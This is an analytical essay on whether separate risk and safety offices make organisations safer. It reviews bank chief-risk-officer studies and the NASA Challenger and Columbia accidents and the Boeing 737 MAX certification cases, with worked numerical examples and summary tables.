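A company with many sites could learn more than all these surveys have by running an experiment. It might randomly assign ten of 40 sites to each combination of embedded or separate safety and ethics staff and a values-based or rule-based programme. Both comparisons would then use all 40 sites, 20 against 20. Instead of asking for opinions, outside auditors could plant harmless faults, such as a missing signature on a test record, and count how many the employees reported. Forty sites would probably be too few to detect a small difference,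 but they might reveal a large one.

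## Does a separate risk officer make others take less care?

A separate office can do its own job well and still leave an organisation less safe if everyone else stops worrying because the office exists. Most of the data on this licensing effect comes from banks. Around 2000, many American banks appointed a chief risk officer (CRO), an executive who oversees risk across the whole bank. Banks have to publish a lot about their finances, so researchers could compare those that had a CRO with those that didn't.

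### More derivatives at banks with a risk officer

In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Pernell, Jung and Dobbin studied banks' holdings of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a borrower's ability to repay. The study covered the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010, according to the University of Toronto, where Pernell taught. Banks with a chief risk officer (CRO) were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds: privately negotiated options and swaps, and credit derivatives, which pay out if a borrower defaults. They were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer.

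The university gives the example of JP Morgan, whose credit derivatives covered $366 million of underlying assets in 2002, when it promoted a CRO, and more than $8 billion by 2008. Both amounts look a thousand times too small, since JP Morgan's credit derivatives ran to trillions of dollars by 2008, but the growth of more than twentyfold is plausible. Even so, this growth is weak evidence of the CRO's effect, much weaker than the comparison across 157 banks, because the whole market for credit derivatives was growing very fast in those years.

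Even that comparison doesn't show whether the appointment or the plan to trade more derivatives came first. A bank that plans to trade more derivatives has a good reason to hire someone to watch them. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations had stronger risk functions. Pernell argues that banks made these appointments to show regulators that they were complying with new laws, which would make the appointments partly independent of trading plans. But the laws applied to many banks at once, so they don't explain why one bank appointed a CRO years before another.

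### Risk experts who wanted higher returns

Dobbin and his co-authors suggest two ways in which a CRO could have encouraged risky derivatives. The first is that CROs arrived with the aim of "maximizing risk-adjusted returns". Pernell says that risk managers gained influence during the financial troubles of the 1980s and lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when few people feared a catastrophe. To show bank leaders that they were still useful, they began to stress how they could raise profits. According to Pernell, quoted in Newswise (2017), they saw derivatives as tools to bring risk "up to the edge of allowable limits".

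This aim sounds cautious, but it can favour the riskier of two choices. A common measure of risk-adjusted return divides expected profit by the capital a bank must set aside in case things go badly:

risk-adjusted return = expected profit / capital at risk

Suppose one trading desk expects to earn $1 million with $10 million at risk, a 10% return, and another expects to earn $3 million with $20 million at risk, a 15% return. A risk officer whose job is to prevent large losses would prefer the first desk, but one whose job is to maximise risk-adjusted returns would prefer the second, although it could lose twice as much.

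The measure also depends on an accurate estimate of risk. If the second desk actually has $40 million at risk, its return is 7.5%, and the officer has chosen the worse desk by her own measure. Such mistakes are more likely with new derivatives, because nobody has yet seen how they behave in a crisis.

Anette Mikes, a management scholar who did field research in banks, describes similar ambitions in *Risk Management at Crunch Time*. Risk staff wanted to be partners of the business, but they understood this in different ways. Some wanted to be strategic advisers, whose expertise would influence key decisions. Others wanted to be strategic controllers, who would build risk measurement into the way the bank judged performance. For example, an adviser might argue at a meeting against buying a mortgage lender. A controller would calculate how much capital the lender's loans put at risk and charge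 the cost of that capital against the profits of the division that wanted to buy it.

Mikes also distinguishes quantitative enthusiasts, who trust risk models enough to base business decisions on them, from quantitative sceptics, who treat the models' output as a starting point for judgement. A sceptic can object to a trade because she doesn't understand it, which is harder for an enthusiast to do if the model estimates a high return for the trade's risk.

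Mikes thinks each role can suit some banks and not others, and recommends that banks make clear what they expect from risk management. Otherwise a board may believe it has hired someone to prevent disasters, while the chief risk officer believes her job is to help the bank earn more from the risks it takes. An independent reporting line would not correct this misunderstanding. The argument for a separate office depends on its staff having different aims from the managers they check, which is not true of an officer who has adopted the traders' aims, regardless of who sets her pay.

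### Managers who let down their guard

Pernell and her colleagues call the other explanation "organizational licensing". Trading-desk managers may have taken the appointment of a CRO as a sign that somebody else was dealing with risk, and so done less to police their own desks.

The idea builds on psychologists' work on moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. Applying it to a bank is a considerable stretch, because in moral licensing the same person does the good deed and then relaxes, whereas in a bank the chief executive appoints the CRO and the trading desk managers relax. Their behaviour may be closer to reliance on a colleague, as when a driver stops watching for road signs because a passenger has the map.

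The data on derivatives provide little direct evidence for either explanation, because bank-level holdings look the same under both. A bank may hold more swaps because the CRO recommended them or because the desk manager stopped asking questions about them.

Only the use of newer derivatives grew, which is weak evidence that the increase came from experts who favoured those products rather than from general carelessness among managers. Generally careless managers might have used more futures and forwards as well, although carelessness could also show up mainly where the temptations were greatest.

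Pernell points out that many Canadian banks also appointed CROs before the crisis but got into much less trouble with derivatives. She asks whether Canadian CROs had a different professional agenda, or whether chief executives and investors controlled them better. The contrast suggests that appointing a CRO does not automatically make managers less careful, although Canadian managers may also have become less careful but done less damage, perhaps because fewer dangerous products were available to them.

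An increase in risk does not always mean a decrease in care. A bank that can measure its risks better may sensibly decide to take more of them, and its desk managers may be as careful as before. To find licensing, a researcher would need to observe what the managers did, for example how many trades they questioned or refused before and after the CRO arrived.

Pernell presents licensing only as a possibility. A later Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland paper, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), is less careful. It summarises her study as attributing the increase in risk to moral licensing and omits the other explanation. The bank studies make licensing a reasonable suspicion but have not established it.

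### Stronger risk functions and smaller losses

Ellul and Yerramilli studied almost the same years and reached a more favourable conclusion about risk staff. Their sample was 72 large US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They used annual reports and other filings to build a risk management index for each one, measuring whether the bank had an officer in charge of risk, how important that officer was, and how well the board oversaw risk.

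Their main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 or 13 days. If the shares fell by an average of 4% on those days, the bank's tail risk was 0.04.

Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, as well as fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets and better returns for shareholders. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year went with lower tail risk in the next. This was also true when the researchers compared each bank with itself in other years, so a permanently cautious culture can't explain the whole result.

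A change in a bank's appetite for risk could still make it look as if the risk office had reduced the risk. After a scare, for example, a bank may cut its exposure and strengthen its risk office in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge that the office's effect is very hard to separate from such a change in appetite. One of their checks used changes in the index at similar banks, since a bank may copy its peers for reasons unrelated to its own risk. This helps only partly, because news that alarms a bank's peers probably alarms the bank too.

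They also looked at what banks did after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. Banks with high tail risk that year had weaker risk functions over the next eleven years than other banks, and did not improve them any faster. If banks chose their risk controls to match their risks, those that lost most in the crisis should have strengthened their controls most. The finding suggests instead that a bank's habits shape both its risks and its risk office, which makes it harder to credit the office with the good results.

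A risk manager's power within the bank seems to matter. Ellul and Yerramilli cite a study of mortgage lenders by Keys and colleagues, who measured a risk manager's power by her share of the total pay of the five best-paid executives. Where that share was larger, fewer of the lender's mortgages defaulted. Formal risk posts alone don't guarantee safety. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) notes that JP Morgan had both a chief risk officer and a board risk committee when its London investment office lost $6 billion in 2012.

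### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied whom the chief risk officer (CRO) reported to. They collected data on 372 US banks as of 2006. Only 49 reported having a CRO on the executive board. They had information on reporting lines for about 85 banks, most of them large. They then tracked the banks' share prices from July 2007 to December 2008, and also measured their return on equity.

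Banks whose CRO reported directly to the board of directors did significantly better in the crisis than other banks, and banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Aebi and his colleagues had expected this, because a chief executive who wants growth may overrule an officer who wants to limit risk. Most of their other measures of how banks governed risk did not correlate significantly with performance.

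This comes closer than any other bank study to testing the choice between an embedded unit and a separate office, but both of the offices it compares are separate. One answers to the chief executive, who has a stronger interest in growth, though its CRO is still independent of the trading desks.

The study also found that banks with more independent boards did no better in the crisis, and on some measures did worse. The researchers suggest that boards had pushed banks to earn more for shareholders, and so to take more risk. But then it's odd that having the CRO report to the board would protect a bank. Perhaps the boards that asked to hear from the CRO directly were unusually cautious, and their caution affected the results more than the reporting line did. Aebi and his colleagues concede that they had no good way to rule out such hidden differences.

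An experiment with auditors gives another reason for doubt. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, asked 172 experienced internal auditors to judge the risk of fraud in a company. The researchers varied the level of risk and whether the auditor reported to management or to the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the accounts. Most guidance favours reporting to the committee because managers may be committing the fraud.

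The auditors felt more personally threatened when reporting a high risk to the committee than when reporting it to management. As a result, they gave the committee lower assessments of fraud risk, even though reporting to it was supposed to let them speak freely.

A plausible reason is that the board may respond to a report by opening an investigation, whereas a manager would start by discussing the problem. The auditor will still have to work with the managers she has reported, and she may look foolish if she is wrong. A junior auditor who is unsure of her suspicion can therefore be more afraid of telling the board than of telling a manager.

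Norman and colleagues also tested whether auditors would judge fraud risk better if they assessed its parts separately, such as managers' motives and opportunities, before giving an overall figure. They found that this did not affect internal auditors the way it affects external ones, and did not bring the expected benefits. A better assessment form is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

The experiment doesn't contradict the bank study, because a board may receive softer warnings than management would and still act on more of them. But the experiment means that a direct line to the board should come with an informal way for people to raise doubts before they are sure.

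### Why the findings can all be true

The studies of banks reached different conclusions partly because they asked different questions.

| | What the researchers compared | What they measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pernell and colleagues** | Banks with and without a CRO | Holdings of derivatives | More of the riskiest kinds at banks with a CRO |
| **Ellul and Yerramilli** | Stronger and weaker risk functions | Losses on the worst days for the bank's shares | Smaller losses where the function was stronger |
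| **Aebi and colleagues** | CROs who reported to the board or to the chief executive | Share returns and profits in the crisis | Better results with a line to the board, worse with a line to the chief executive |

Studies also define "chief risk officer" differently. Balasubramanyan and colleagues point out that Ellul and Yerramilli included chief lending, credit and compliance officers who had company-wide responsibility. By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer by this definition. With no banks left to compare that lacked one, their results from then on are about how much influence the officer had and how well the board oversaw risk.

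The strength of the officer also determines how much damage licensing could do. Let *m* be the share of bad trades that desk managers stop themselves, and *r* the share of the remainder that the risk officer stops. Then

share stopped = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − r)

Suppose managers stop 60% of bad trades when there is no risk officer, but take less care and stop only 50% once there is one. If the officer stops half of the bad trades that get past them, the bank stops 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% in total, more than before it hired her. If she stops only a tenth, the bank stops 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 55%, less than before. With the more effective officer, the managers' own rate would have to fall below 20% before hiring her made the bank worse at stopping bad trades.

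These numbers are invented, but they show that a licensing effect could exist without being a reason to avoid a separate office. An office with little power is more worrying, because it gives managers an excuse to relax and stops very little itself.

This doesn't fully reconcile the studies. Pernell says that banks gave their new CROs a lot more power, so these were not simply weak officers whom traders ignored. Her first explanation fits this better, since a powerful officer who wants higher returns can do more to spread risky products than a powerless one. The studies also conflict directly over derivatives. Aebi and his colleagues report that an earlier version of Ellul and Yerramilli's study found less trading in off-balance-sheet derivatives at banks with strong risk functions. Either the strength of the risk function matters more than the presence of a CRO, or one of the two results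 reflects some other difference between the banks.

### When the law forced banks to appoint one

A later change in American law allowed a more direct test of the effect of appointing a CRO. Rules that followed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a CRO, and those with at least $10 billion to have a risk committee on their board. Some banks already met these requirements and others had to change. A bank that appoints a CRO because the law requires it is less likely to be doing so as part of a plan to trade more derivatives.

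Balasubramanyan and colleagues used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They took the change in risk at banks that the law forced to act, and subtracted the change at banks that already complied:

effect = (change at forced banks) − (change at banks that already complied)

The study compared 14 banks that were forced to have a risk committee with 38 others, and found no effect. It also found none when it compared banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold. For CROs, it had only four forced banks and 19 others to compare. It estimated that a CRO *increased* the volatility of a bank's shares by 0.004, or about 23% of the typical level.

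Taken alone, this looks like striking support for licensing. But the banks that already had a CRO had seen their risk rise more during the financial crisis, so it had further to fall afterwards. Say volatility fell from 0.024 to 0.015 at those banks and from 0.020 to 0.015 at the forced ones. The formula gives

(0.015 − 0.020) − (0.015 − 0.024) = +0.004

and the new CROs appear to have raised risk, although both groups ended at the same level. When the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They found no significant effect on derivatives trading either, and concluded that neither requirement had changed risk.

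Four banks are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Regular stress tests and new trading rules also arrived in the same period, and may have left managers less room to be careless. The researchers counted someone as a CRO only if her title contained the word "risk". A bank that renamed its chief credit officer "chief risk officer" would therefore count as having appointed one, though its traders might have dealt with the same person, doing much the same job, for years.

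## Who can stop the engineers: NASA and Boeing

NASA, the American space agency, has struggled for decades with a problem that banks can also have, where an executive becomes chief risk officer without any change in who may refuse a trade. NASA gave its safety staff new offices or powers after fatal accidents in 1967, 1986 and 2003, but investigators of the second and third accidents found that these staff still depended on managers whose work they checked. Boeing, the aircraft maker, changed whom its engineers reported to in 2019, after two of its airliners had crashed.

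### The silent safety program

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, noticed after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. It titled a chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program".

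The evening before the launch, engineers and managers held a teleconference about the cold weather. Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama was responsible for them. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, says Thiokol's engineers warned that cold O-rings could cause a disaster, but the company's executives and Marshall's project managers rejected a delay. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, and the team that made the main decisions during the countdown did not include one either.

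NASA had few safety staff. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety overall and had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%. At Kennedy Space Center in Florida, most of the safety offices reported to the supervisors who prepared shuttles for launch. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. The units at Kennedy and Marshall were thus embedded, and some of them shrank after NASA declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982, although it was flying more often.

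The safety staff also missed a trend in their own data. Only one of the first nine shuttle flights had a problem with an O-ring in a field joint, the kind that failed on Challenger. More than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, had the same problem. Wiley Bunn, the head of reliability and quality assurance at Marshall, said that if his staff had assembled the figures properly, "the data just jumps off the page at you".

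That is easier to say after an accident. "More than half" means at least nine of those 16 flights, and so at least eight of the 15 before the last one. Suppose exactly nine problems had fallen at random on the first 24 flights. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k flights out of n, the chance that at most one problem fell on the first nine flights is

[C(15, 9) + 9 × C(15, 8)] / C(24, 9) = 62,920 / 1,307,504 ≈ 5%

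A one-in-twenty coincidence justifies an investigation but doesn't prove that anything has changed. Investigators would have had a promising lead, because technicians had doubled the air pressure they used to test the joints for leaks. The higher pressure sometimes blew holes in the putty that protected the O-rings. Jesse Moore, the official in charge of space flight, heard at a review that the higher pressure would reduce the erosion. Nobody told him that technicians had been using it since the problems became frequent.

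Pressure from production managers does not explain all of this. In 1983, the shuttle programme stopped requiring its centres to report most safety problems and trends to the programme's managers at Johnson Space Center in Houston. Johnson's own safety director had submitted the change, and he later explained that he was trying to streamline the system. He might have made the same choice under an independent boss.

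The power to stop a launch lay in the wrong part of NASA. After severe O-ring erosion on a flight in 1985, the Marshall Space Flight Center placed a formal launch constraint on the next six flights, meaning the problem was serious enough to justify not launching. The rules required Marshall to tell the programme's senior managers, but it did not, and the flights went ahead.

The Rogers Commission concluded that an effective safety organisation could have prevented the accident. That seems right about the missed trend, because staff with enough time and data might have found the cause months earlier. But a safety representative at the teleconference might not have changed the decision, because managers had already overruled the engineers who knew the joint best. NASA had also rejected its own engineers' judgement that the joint's design was unacceptable. A safety representative would have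 needed the authority to stop the launch, or influence with someone who had that authority.

### A new office that programmes still paid for

The commission recommended a safety office under an associate administrator, who would report directly to the head of NASA and have direct authority over safety across the agency. NASA created the office in July 1986. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the associate administrator never received that direct authority, and that safety staff at the centres still depended on the centres and other programmes for money. Congress's auditors had objected in 1990 that the centres' safety offices got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee, but NASA did not centralise the funding.

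NASA's shuttle programme "bought" safety work from a centre's safety organisation, so the amount of safety work depended on the programme's budget. A manager over budget could save money by ordering less scrutiny of her own project. The safety engineers also knew that the programme paid their salaries, so she could put pressure on them without making threats.

At NASA's Johnson Space Center, one official represented the centre, the shuttle programme and the headquarters safety office at critical points in the safety process. The headquarters office was separate from the programme on the organisation chart. But the official ran a review for headquarters before each launch and also advised the programme's manager on safety, so he was in effect reviewing his own work.

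The shuttle Columbia launched in January 2003. A piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and struck the left wing, and the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth, killing seven people. During the flight, a team of engineers asked for images of the wing. Shuttle managers refused, so the engineers had to show there was a danger without the pictures that might have revealed it. Their 40-minute briefing was reduced to a three-minute item at the mission managers' meeting. Other engineers discussed their fears by email, but the emails never reached those managers.

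This time, safety staff sat with the engineers who assessed the damage and the managers who ran the mission, but the board found that they were "largely silent". NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at "the mere glimmer of a problem". That rule made little difference to safety staff, who lacked the people and money to do their own analysis. They could either approve what the programme's engineers gave them or argue in a meeting against people who knew more.

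Better access to experts might have helped as much as more independence. Engineers estimated the damage from the foam that struck the shuttle Columbia with a computer model called Crater, although the foam was 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. Boeing, a contractor on the shuttle, had recently moved this analysis from California to Houston, and the new team did not ask the more experienced California team for help. Safety staff did not step in, and even a safety engineer whose salary was fully independent could have made the same mistake if she didn't understand the model's limits.

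The board thought NASA's safety practices on the shop floor were effective and that the main weakness was in the safety of the whole system. But it warned that quality inspectors embedded in Kennedy's shuttle-processing divisions could become too familiar with the work they were checking.

### The authority that the Columbia board wanted

The shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, cost and technical requirements, and the waivers to those requirements. A waiver allows a shuttle to fly with a part that does not meet a requirement. Of 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, 3,233 (77%) had waivers. More than 36% of those waivers, over 1,100, had not been reviewed in ten years. Board member Stephen Turcotte said that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins", as the aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported.

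The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the requirements. Its main powers would be to

- set the technical standards for every shuttle project and be the only body that could waive them
- run the systems for recording hazards and possible failures, and analyse trends in them
- decide which events counted as anomalies
- verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch.

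Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct control over the shuttle's safety staff. NASA would then have two independent groups, as in the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which the board had studied.

Deciding what counts as an anomaly affects what everyone else can learn. NASA's problem database included foam strikes only if someone had declared them anomalies, so it understated how often they happened. Foam had struck a booster two flights before Columbia's final one, but managers did not treat the strike as a warning, and nobody mentioned it at Columbia's flight readiness review. Under the board's plan, someone with no launch date to meet would have decided whether that strike needed an explanation.

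The board supported its proposal with a comparison from military spaceflight. The Aerospace Corporation, a research centre funded by the US government, independently verifies for the Air Force that rockets are ready to launch. According to the corporation's briefing, these launches had a 2.9% probability of failure, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. But the two groups also had different rockets, budgets and payloads. The Air Force probably paid for more careful engineering as well as independent checks, so the figures do not show how many failures the checks prevented.

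NASA first built something close to what the board wanted. Its Independent Technical Authority gave power over technical standards to engineers called technical warrant holders, who had their own budgets and managers. They relied on "trusted agents", engineers who assisted them while still working on projects. In 2006, NASA replaced this arrangement with one that ran mainly through the engineering leaders of its centres, while safety and medical officials had separate authority in their own fields. The change brought authority closer to the work, but it also gave more responsibility to centres that depended on the programmes for much of their business.

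### A simulation of success and collapse

Before that change, NASA asked a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to help it assess the risks of the first version. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, simulated the shuttle programme as a set of quantities that affect one another over time. For example, successful launches raise managers' expectations, which increases the pressure to launch more often. Successful launches also make people complacent, so the programme spends less on safety. Accidents may not follow for years, which makes the cuts look harmless and encourages further cuts.

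The full model had nine parts. Together they covered

- the level of risk and the rate of launches
- the age and maintenance of the shuttles
- money for safety, the skills of safety staff and the effectiveness of their work
- how the programme learned from incidents and how successful its managers thought it was
- the technical authority itself.

The researchers tested each part alone before connecting it to the others. For instance, the part that allocated money to safety had to keep spending constant when nobody was pressing for cuts.

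They then ran the model 200 times, each time randomly changing the settings that described the authority by up to 30% in either direction. In more than 75% of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. In the rest, its credibility rose quickly and then collapsed, and serious incidents and accidents became frequent.

Even in the successful runs, people began to think of safety as a solved problem after a period of enthusiasm, and the programme moved resources to more urgent work. The authority's credibility then declined somewhat and settled at a level that depended on the quality of the safety analyses it received. In the unsuccessful runs, the authority had too little money, staff or support, and lost its influence. Accidents later brought more money for safety, but by then the authority had lost too much credibility to use it well. Overwhelmed staff started granting many waivers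 so that flights could continue.

To see how such a tipping point can arise, suppose the authority can investigate 20 problems a month. It keeps up if 19 arrive each month, but if 22 arrive, the backlog grows by two a month and reaches 24 after a year. Its staff may then rush, so some repairs fail and the same problems come back.

The group had also listed 250 risks to the authority. An authority can fail by approving something unsafe, forbidding something safe, taking too long, or deciding well without affecting what anyone does. About 75% of the risks corresponded to something in the model, so the researchers could rank those by how strongly they responded to changes in the model's settings. They also looked for early signs of trouble. Growth in the number of waivers became noticeable only once risk was already rising fast. The number of problems under investigation gave an earlier warning,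 provided that people were still reporting problems. Another promising sign was whether the authority could keep recruiting the best engineers, who have a good idea of which jobs carry influence.

Dulac and colleagues also found a weakness in the authority's use of embedded staff. Warrant holders were protected from project budgets and deadlines, but the trusted agents they depended on for information were not. The warrant holders also relied on safety analyses by NASA and contractor employees outside the authority. Depending on these people limited the warrant holders' own independence.

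The figure of 75% is not a forecast of the authority's chance of success. It depends on how much the researchers allowed the settings to vary. In an invented version with a single setting, the plan gives the authority a strength of 1 and it succeeds if its actual strength is above 0.85. If the actual strength can fall anywhere within 30% of the plan, the share of successful runs is

(1.30 − 0.85) / (1.30 − 0.70) = 75%

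With a range of 15% either way, every run would succeed. With 60%, only 62.5% would, although the plan is the same.

The researchers also built some of the model's apparent findings into its assumptions. In an earlier version, they represented the authority by giving safety decision-makers more power and improving reports and reviews, and found that risk could then fall much further. The runs simulated 1,000 months, or about 83 years, while the shuttle flew for only 30. NASA's own technical authority programme paid for part of the research. The simulation is still useful for exploring how an independent office might decay, but it doesn't measure how much safer such an office makes anyone.

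### Technical authority over someone else's spacecraft

NASA now buys many of its flights from companies, so its engineers may have to judge vehicles the agency does not own. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the 1967 accident, addressed this problem in a report released on 25 February 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) lists the panel's four principles for technical authority: independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards across programmes, enough resources and lasting support from leaders.

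The panel thought the type of contract could weaken the authority. NASA had used fixed-price contracts for crewed spacecraft that companies were still developing, including Boeing's Starliner capsule. Under such a contract, the company usually pays for an unexpected test out of its own profit, so it has a reason to resist one. The panel found that the contracts had reduced NASA's ability to maintain enough technical oversight and had affected how many engineers worked on a project and how they verified its safety. NASA has classified Starliner's crewed test flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The agency has not yet defined what authority it will have on commercial space stations that it neither owns nor operates.

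Staff numbers are another concern. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that budget cuts will leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960. When NASA announced the panel's report, it included technical authority and the workforce among its biggest connected challenges. An engineer with the formal right to refuse waivers may sign some without reading them properly if she has 30 requests on her desk.

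NASA also uses independent panels called Standing Review Boards, which assess a programme's technical approach, risks, cost and schedule. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2025) describes them as the agency's main tool for independent assessment. Their members come from inside and outside NASA, which helps keep them independent. But they review programmes periodically, so they may learn about a shortcut late.

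### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, must approve the design of every new American airliner. It doesn't have enough engineers to check every part itself, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturers. Since 2009 Boeing has had a large unit of employees who do this. They check whether designs and test results meet the rules and, if so, approve them on the FAA's behalf. The FAA reserves some decisions for its own staff.

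Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturer and dealt with them directly. The newer system let Boeing choose and manage the members of the unit, while the FAA supervised the unit as a whole. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had a few dozen staff. The members had a duty to the regulator, but the company paid them, so they had much the same conflict of interest as safety staff who report to a project manager.

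Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. In September 2020, the US House transportation committee published an investigation that described an internal Boeing survey from 2016. In the survey, 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. An international team of regulators had also found signs of undue pressure in 2019. These findings show that many members of the unit felt the conflict of interest, but not how many approvals it changed, since someone can feel pressure and resist it.

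Some people at Boeing had noticed the danger. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and he judged the result catastrophic. According to the House committee, employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test but did not tell the agency. In 2015 an engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could cause a problem with the software.

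### A new reporting line for Boeing's engineers

In September 2019 Boeing announced that its engineers would report through the company's chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. Until then they had reported mainly to the leaders of the businesses and aircraft programmes they worked for, and only secondarily to the chief engineer. Boeing also created a safety organisation to oversee the unit that acted for the FAA and to investigate complaints of undue pressure, and its board set up a permanent safety committee.

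This separated engineering from programme management, but it did not fully separate safety from engineering, because the new safety organisation reported to the chief engineer as well as to the board's committee. A chief engineer may resist a programme manager's pressure to cut a test but find it harder to accept that his own department's design is bad. The Rogers Commission had criticised Marshall for a similar arrangement, in which quality staff worked under the director responsible for hardware. Boeing's was better in one respect, because its safety staff also reported to the board.

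Congress passed a law in 2020 that prohibited interference with employees who act for the FAA and required an independent panel of experts to review companies such as Boeing. The panel reported in February 2024 that the reorganisation had left managers with fewer opportunities to interfere with members of the unit or retaliate against them. But it found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions on pay and on whom to furlough first. The panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety culture.

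A month before the panel reported, a plug filling an unused door opening blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Factory workers had removed the plug during repairs and put it back without its four bolts. In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. The new reporting line covered engineers, not the factory workers who left out the bolts, so the accident provides little evidence about whether the line worked.

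A more relevant case dates from about the same time. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the aircraft did not comply with the rules. If the allegation is true, the member did see the problem, but schedule pressure still reached the people who were supposed to be protected from it more than four years after the reorganisation.

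The FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years from June 2025, and that September it began to let the company issue some final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again. Boeing and the FAA would alternate weeks. This lets the FAA compare its inspections with Boeing's, which it could not do if it delegated everything or nothing. If FAA inspectors regularly find more faults in their weeks than Boeing finds in its own, the FAA will have evidence that Boeing's staff are missing faults or not reporting them.

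### Where the warnings stopped

The three disasters differ in who saw the danger, who reported it and what managers did about it.

| | Who saw the danger | Who reported it | What happened to the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Challenger** | Thiokol's engineers; safety staff missed the trend | The engineers, the night before launch | Managers overruled it |
| **Columbia** | Engineers suspected damage but had no images | The engineers, in part; safety staff were largely silent | Managers refused the images, and emails did not reach them |
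| **737 MAX** | Some engineers and a test pilot | Some raised it inside Boeing | Boeing kept the design, and the FAA did not learn of the simulator test |

NASA's safety staff did not see the danger before the Challenger accident and did not speak up before the Columbia accident. At Boeing, people who were supposed to act for the regulator did not pass on what they knew. In all three cases, some engineers outside the safety office had doubts. A separate office would have helped them only if they could reach it and it could act on their doubts.

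Changing the reporting line was not enough at either organisation. NASA let its safety chief report directly to the top of the agency in 1986 but left much of the money with the programmes. Boeing changed its engineers' reporting line in 2019, but in 2024 members of the FAA unit could still lose pay for displeasing a manager. Neither organisation tried complete independence, so neither case is a fair test of it. After BP's disasters, Hopkins recommended that senior safety specialists evaluate other specialists' work, which would have dealt more directly with Boeing's remaining weakness.

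NASA's safety staff also lacked the power to stop a launch. In 2002, before Columbia's last flight, a task force advised NASA to give an independent safety group one of "three keys" to the certificate a shuttle needed to fly. NASA and its main contractor would hold the other two, and no shuttle could launch without all three. The Columbia board did not consider this a perfect solution, but it agreed that an independent group should be able to shut down launch preparations.

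### Learning from two lost shuttles

An investigator who knows how a flight ended can easily find the warning that mattered, but it is much harder to recognise beforehand. Suppose engineers had raised concerns about just 1% of the shuttle's 4,222 most critical components on each flight. That would be about 42 concerns a flight, or roughly 5,700 over the shuttle's 135 flights. NASA lost two shuttles on those flights. If a safety office had stopped every flight with an open concern, the shuttle would never have launched, so a safety office also needs to be good at telling serious concerns from minor ones. Accident reports provide little evidence of that skill because they rarely cover concerns that came to nothing.

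Investigators also have to choose what to call a cause. Leveson (2004) argues in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* that any model of how accidents happen can filter what investigators consider. She writes that the choice of events to include is subjective, except for the physical events closest to the loss. The Columbia board deliberately looked for organisational causes and found many. A board with a different model might have put more emphasis on the foam or the budget.

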